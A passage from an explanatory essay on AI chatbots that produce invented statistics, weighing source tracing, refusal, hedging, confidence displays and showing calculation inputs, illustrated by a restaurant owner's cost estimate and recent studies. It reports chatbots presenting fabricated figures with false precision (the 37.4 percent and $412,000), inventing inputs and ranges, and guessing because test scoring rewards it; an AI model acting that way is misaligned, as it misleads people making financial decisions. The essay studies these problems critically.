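Such measures make a figure traceable, but somebody still has to trace it before it goes into a report or a loan application. A publisher or employer could require every figure to carry a source that a named person has opened. The cases of recent years suggest how that rule would need to be worded:

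- Requiring a source would have stopped EY's claim that 72 percent of loyalty programmes had suffered theft or fraud, at least until someone found one.
- Requiring someone to open the source would have exposed the nonexistent papers in Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador.
- Many of the sources in KPMG's report existed but did not support the claims, so the person would also have to find the claim in the source.
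- The invented marketing statistics on StateGlobe would pass even that test, because they were on the page exactly as cited. To catch those, the person would have to ask who measured them and how.

The duty to disclose AI-generated evidence in the New York trust case lets the other side know that a model was involved, but it doesn't establish where a number came from.

A useful source note can be short. For the restaurant failure rate, it could read: "Bureau of Labor Statistics, US accommodation and food services; 82.5 percent of businesses opened in March 2013 were operating a year later; 100 − 82.5 = 17.5." Anyone can repeat the lookup and the subtraction and see that the figure is more than a decade old.

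### Where a good source is not enough

A system that ties numbers to a database is only as reliable as the database. If someone connected Solatorio's checker to StateGlobe, the checker would mark StateGlobe's invented statistics as verified. Digital signatures, which the protocol can include, would prove that the figures came from StateGlobe and that nobody had altered them since, but not that anyone had measured them. Solatorio acknowledges this and promises only that a number corresponds to the chosen source.

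Calculations are another weak point. A model can start from a genuine statistic and reach a conclusion that the source contradicts. For example, it could take the 17.5 percent first-year failure rate and assume that the same share of the remaining businesses fails every year. The share that survives five years would then be

0.825⁵ ≈ 0.38, or 38 percent.

This 38 percent is close to the 37.4 percent chance that the chatbot gave the restaurant owner. An answer could cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the starting figure, and a link to the bureau would make the 38 percent look well sourced. But the bureau's own table shows a higher survival rate, 55.3 percent, because the failure rate falls after the first year.

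The checker also doesn't mark sound calculations, because it compares only single published values. Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work. The owner's estimate of $226,000, from 2,000 square feet at a surveyed $113 per square foot, would get no mark and so would look just like the fabricated $412,000 on the screen. For now, showing the calculation is the better protection.

Some quantities, probably including the average cost of opening a restaurant in one small town, have no source because nobody has measured them. A database should report that it has no such figure, but the systems tested so far often returned something anyway. In the first of Google's two systems, between 21 and 27 percent of the figures from Data Commons were wrong because it had misread the question or returned a loosely related statistic, often for lack of a closer one. The European Central Bank's prototype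 was supposed to decline 81 of its test questions, including some about datasets that do not exist, but it answered 31 of them.

A real figure from a related data series may be harder to doubt than an invented one. If the owner asks about her town and gets an official-looking average for the whole state, the number is real and the link works, so she will notice the substitution only if she reads the label.

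### Whether readers open the source

Tying a number to its source helps most if people look at the source, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Solatorio cites earlier research suggesting that users often assume a cited number matches its source, and leaves it to later studies to examine how people respond to verification marks.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked outside raters to compare the first system's answers with the ordinary model's. The raters preferred the first system's answers 62 percent of the time for the smaller version and 76 percent for the larger. These percentages measure preference and don't show what the raters checked. The researchers suspect that raters simply preferred answers with more statistics. The smaller version's own statistics were nearly all wrong.

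StateGlobe's traffic suggested that ChatGPT's users seldom open the page behind a figure. The European Central Bank's prototype, which displays its best match alongside other series that might fit, gives some idea of what they miss. The first result is the right series 55 percent of the time, and the top five include it 79 percent of the time, though the user still has to recognise it. Designers could make the right series easier to recognise by putting the definition in the sentence instead of behind a link. "17.5 percent of US food and accommodation businesses that opened in March 2013 closed within a year" takes longer to read than "17.5 percent of restaurants fail", but a reader can see at once that the figure is old and covers hotels as well as restaurants.

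## Refusing a figure, showing uncertainty, or estimating first

When the owner asks for a number that has no source, such as the average cost of opening a restaurant in her town, a chatbot can decline to give a figure, give one with a warning, or work out a rough estimate and show her the steps. She can also protect herself by settling on her own estimate before she asks.

### The case for refusing

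Abstention means that a model declines to give a figure because it has no basis for one. The main argument for it is that a doubtful number can influence even people who know it is doubtful. Wilson, Houston and colleagues found that warnings did not reliably stop students from shifting their estimates towards a number on a slip of paper. If the chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but perhaps $412,000", the owner's next estimate may still be higher because she saw that figure.

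Warnings also tend to disappear when people copy a figure, a problem an AI avoids by refusing to give one. A loan application, for example, has a box for the start-up cost but no room for a warning that the figure is uncertain. The loan officer gets only the number, and so does any journalist or chatbot that uses it later.

The evidence on warnings is indirect, because telling people that numbers can sway them is different from telling them that a particular number has no basis. The second kind of warning might work better, but it probably wouldn't work completely, since participants in the German dissertation on worthless advice gave some weight even to numbers they believed a computer had drawn at random.

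### The case for made-up numbers

Scott Alexander's blog post *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) argues that an invented number is often better than none. Alexander describes a student in a probability class who refused to estimate the chance that his computer would break in a given month, because he would be making the number up. Alexander replies that even an invented 5 percent reflects the fact that computers seldom break in any one month. If the real figure were 20 percent, the guess would be wrong by a factor of four but still more useful than no information.

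His stronger example is the mammogram problem. In its usual version, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and it also flags 9.6 percent of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

The correct answer is 7.8 percent, but most doctors say about 80. If a doctor can't remember how common the disease is and guesses 3 percent, the formula gives 20 percent. A guess of 10 percent, ten times too high, gives 48 percent, which is still closer than 80.

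The doctor's invented number helps because it reflects some knowledge and because she knows which number she invented. A chatbot's figure may also reflect some knowledge, since models often get the size of a cost roughly right, but its usefulness depends on what the reader already knows. Someone with no idea whether a restaurant costs $40,000 or $4 million learns a lot from a figure of $412,000, so refusing to give one most hurts the people who know the least. The owner has already worked out a rough cost from published surveys, so the same figure is more likely to pull her away from a better estimate.

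One commenter on the post wrote that someone who states a 0.05 probability sounds as if he got it from a technical manual, while someone who says "a fairly small chance" makes clear that he hasn't looked into it. Alexander agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers. The same commenter pointed out that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A person might say 50 percent about a coin after 10,000 tosses and also about a match between two unknown teams, but only the second estimate should change much when new information arrives.

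Expressing uncertainty in words has its own problem, because readers disagree about what the words mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people differed widely over the meaning of "very confident". The accuracy of a number is also easier to score, because scoring a word like "likely" requires first deciding what it meant.

### What developers want models to do

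OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking puts refusal above every wrong answer and below every right one, but it doesn't set how sure a model should be before it answers. If a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a hedged right one does good, the penalty formula given earlier puts the confidence threshold at 50 percent. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75 percent. Estimates also aren't simply right or wrong. An estimate of $290,000 is useful if the bill comes to $310,000 and harmful if it comes to $600,000.

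By default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer requests them. This reduces false precision, but readers interpret such phrases differently. Under these rules, the chatbot could give the restaurant owner a percentage because she asked for her chances. But it was wrong to give 37.4 percent without a warning, because the question involved the future, private information and a good deal of money.

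One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard the rules are to apply. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, taken from a web search, is "approximately 6,972,807", which is given to the last digit despite the word "approximately". OpenAI marks another answer as a violation because its figure, 6,109,644, comes from the 2022 census and is probably out of date. The approved figure dates from January 2025 and is 14 percent higher. Population growth alone would have to exceed 4 percent a year to explain that gap, and hardly any country grows that fast. The two sources evidently differ in more than their dates, so "between 6 and 7 million, depending on the source" would be more honest than either answer.

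Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more emphasis on the dangers of saying too little. Anthropic wants Claude to admit when it lacks knowledge, but the document also says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. It also rules out "misleading implicature", or creating a false impression through what a statement implies. The decimal in 37.4 percent implies that somebody calculated the figure, so an invented decimal arguably breaks that rule even if the sentence includes a warning.

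These documents describe what the companies want. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework." *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a "north star" and introduces tests of how well models follow it.

### How well models choose when to abstain

Abstaining works only if a model can identify which answers to withhold. In Kumaran's experiment, every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but the gap ranged from 3 to 26 percentage points.

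The size of that gap largely determines whether refusal is worth the right answers it withholds. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and then withdraws 20 percent of its right answers, or 12. With a gap of 26 percentage points, it also withdraws 46 percent of its wrong answers, or about 18, and the share of correct answers among those that remain rises from 60 to 69 percent. With a gap of 3 points, it withdraws only about nine wrong answers, and the share rises to just 61 percent, although the user still loses 12 right answers.

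Models have an incentive to guess, partly because of how developers score tests, and this makes the problem worse. But even without it, a model would need better information about its own errors before a strict refusal policy made sense for every question.

### An estimate with its inputs

A chatbot can often avoid the choice between a bare figure and no figure by showing a calculation. Suppose the owner plans to take over the closed diner and the chatbot writes:

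2,000 square feet × $113 per square foot × 1.3 for inflation = $293,800, or about $290,000.

The table shows where each input comes from and how far the result moves when that input alone changes.

| Input | Value and range | Basis | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 2,000 sq ft (1,900 to 2,100) | The lease listing | $279,000 to $308,000 |
| Cost per square foot in 2018 | $113 ($80 to $150) | The median is from the RestaurantOwner.com survey, and the range is a guess | $208,000 to $390,000 |
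| Price rise since 2018 | 30% (25 to 40) | A guess that she can check against an official price index | $283,000 to $316,000 |

The cost per square foot matters most, so she should spend her time on that and not on the exact inflation rate. If a contractor quotes $140 per square foot at today's prices, she can replace two of the inputs, which gives $280,000. If she then measures the diner and finds only 1,700 square feet, the estimate falls to $238,000. If the ventilation hood also needs replacing for $35,000 and the quote doesn't cover it, adding it gives $273,000. She can't revise the $412,000 figure this way. If she learned that the diner was smaller than she thought, she would know that the figure should fall, but not by how much.

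The $412,000 figure could still be right, since the cost would be $441,000 with every input at its high end. But if the diner is 2,000 square feet and prices have risen 30 percent since 2018, $412,000 implies about $158 per square foot in 2018 prices, 40 percent above the survey's median. The owner can ask a contractor whether anything about her plan would make it that expensive.

A chatbot that shows the inputs to an estimate can also fabricate those inputs. With no survey to draw on, it can write "$206 per square foot" as easily as "$412,000", and multiplying that rate by a real floor area makes the result look more solid than it is. But the only invented figure is then the rate, and the reader can look for a source for it.

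### Ranges and round numbers

A model can invent a range the same way it invents a single figure. Both ends of "between $380,000 and $450,000" could be made up, even though the range sounds careful.

Ranges are testable in the same way as probabilities, over many cases. If a model gives 80 percent ranges, about 80 percent of them should contain the true value. That test alone would reward ranges so wide that they are useless, so statisticians also penalise width. The usual score for an 80 percent range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower is better. (In general, the multiplier is 2 divided by the share of misses allowed, here 0.2.)

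Suppose the restaurant costs $300,000. The range from $380,000 to $450,000 scores 70 + 10 × 80 = 870, in thousands. The range from $190,000 to $441,000, which comes from setting all three inputs in the table to their low or high ends, gets a better score of 251. If the cost turned out to be $400,000, the narrow range would score better, with 70 against 251. One restaurant isn't enough to tell which method gives better ranges. Part of the wide range also rests on guesses, but the owner can see which part.

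### Showing how sure the model is

Another remedy is to show the model's confidence alongside a figure. Warren and colleagues tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and some of the wrong ones contained false numbers, such as a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100.

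One group saw no indicator. The others saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85 or 30), the same information in a prominent bubble, icons for sources, or those icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, which is still above the midpoint. The difference is about a sixth of the typical spread between people's ratings, and it did not detectably differ between formats.

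Percentages led to slightly less trust than labels, which isn't necessarily a flaw, since many of the answers were wrong. All differences in trust between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

The researchers also interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29, whose different interpretations of a confidence percentage help explain the weak effect. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A confidence percentage can therefore be as ambiguous as a word, unless the display includes an explanation of what it measures.

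The experiment used a screenshot, and participants did not have to make a decision or estimate a quantity, so it is only indirect evidence that a hedge would fail to weaken an anchor.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observed how 192 people decided on answers to eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers. People saw an AI's response to each question, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, and could open its links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw either a single score for the whole response, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

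| Display | Agreed with the AI (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| One score | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Score for each step | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Shaded words | 73.0 | 64.8 |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the shading didn't improve accuracy. Perhaps the unshaded words looked more trustworthy by comparison, though the researchers didn't test that.

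The step-by-step diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it checked less, searching the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in the group without a display, and clicking fewer links. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". The size of the fall in link clicks is uncertain. The main analysis reports a fall from 56 to 32 percent, but a breakdown of the diagram group gives 12 percent when the AI was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, which can't average 32.

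No display made people more accurate, possibly because the researchers deliberately used typical confidence scores, which are often too high for wrong answers. Word-level shading would probably flag some invented figures, but it would miss one that a model gives habitually, such as the fine-tuned Mistral's "USD 1011 million".

The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their software explain what was doubtful in a long answer and suggest what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, this made checking more efficient and less tiring than plain confidence cues did. The sample is tiny, but the idea suits the restaurant owner, who would learn much more from "I have no cost data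 for your town, so ask a contractor for a price per square foot" than from "60 percent confident".

### Writing down an estimate first

Even without better displays, the owner can write down her own estimate before she opens the chatbot, and leave it out of the prompt so that the model doesn't just repeat it.

Writing down her own estimate won't stop the chatbot's figure from influencing her, since people in most of the advice experiments also gave their own estimate first and were still influenced. But if she later learns that the $412,000 had no basis, she can return to her written estimate instead of trying to remember it.

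Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose keeping the two judgments apart altogether. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer either breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability

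ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

For h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, this is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83 percent, which is better than any of the three alone.

Berger and colleagues compared their procedure with ordinary AI advice by recombining about 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten existing datasets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. Their procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When people who received the advice directly disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of such cases.

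The procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with ordinary advice, it did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. People and AI tended to go wrong on the same cases, so the second person often confirmed the mistake. The AI was right 77 percent of the time in these datasets. If the gain and the loss stayed the same size, the procedure would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 percent. That makes it risky for obscure statistics, which even strong models often get wrong when they answer from memory.

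Results also differ between studies. In the trial of doctors described earlier, those who formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

Two cost estimates almost never match exactly, so a version for numbers would need a rule for what counts as agreement. The owner could decide in advance to average the two figures if they are within 20 percent of each other, and otherwise to ask a contractor who has seen neither. Her $250,000 and the chatbot's $412,000 differ by much more than that, so she would ask the contractor. These studies didn't test such a rule, but choosing it beforehand at least prevents her from deciding how much to trust the chatbot after its figure has begun to seem reasonable.

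### Asking for both sides

She could also ask the chatbot why the cost might be much lower than its estimate and why it might be much higher. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something similar with 192 people and an older GPT model. Each participant answered four hard two-option questions on two areas of law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They gave a probability for their answer, talked to the model and then revised. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone knew that the model was usually but not always right.

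People who had read both arguments moved towards the model's own answer by 1.07 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) instead of 1.60. Someone who started at 50 percent would end at 74 percent instead of 83 percent. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Overall accuracy did not clearly improve. It was 73 percent for people who read both arguments and 69 percent for the others, while the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Reading both sides seems to have made people more cautious about the model in general, with no clear sign that they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their probabilities were worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. (By the formula used earlier, both groups would have done worse than someone who always said 50 percent,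 so the paper probably adds the errors for both answers, which doubles the scale.)

In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a newer model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Someone who searches for support for the chatbot's $412,000 figure will probably find a restaurant that cost that much.

### What each remedy prevents and costs

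| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Anyone seeing or copying a baseless figure | Useful rough estimates, and right answers that the model withholds by mistake |
| Hedging in words | Some false precision | Readers interpret the words differently and drop them when they copy the figure |
| Displaying confidence | Little, in the experiments so far | Sometimes more agreement with wrong answers, or fewer outside checks |
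| Showing the inputs | Errors that a reader can find in an input | Time to check them, and a risk that invented inputs look solid |
| Judging separately, then combining | Advice that changes a person's own judgment | Often a second person, and worse results when the AI is wrong |
| Arguing both sides | Some movement towards wrong answers | Some movement towards right answers, and more reading |

For a cost estimate in a loan application, showing the inputs is the best default, because the next reader can correct the figure too. A loan officer who sees "2,000 square feet at $113, plus 30 percent for inflation" can replace the $113 with what other restaurants in the town paid. If the form shows only $412,000, the officer can accept or reject the figure but can't improve it.

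Refusing to give a figure is better when the model has no inputs to show, as with the 37.4 percent for the owner's restaurant. The model can give her the sector's survival rate instead.
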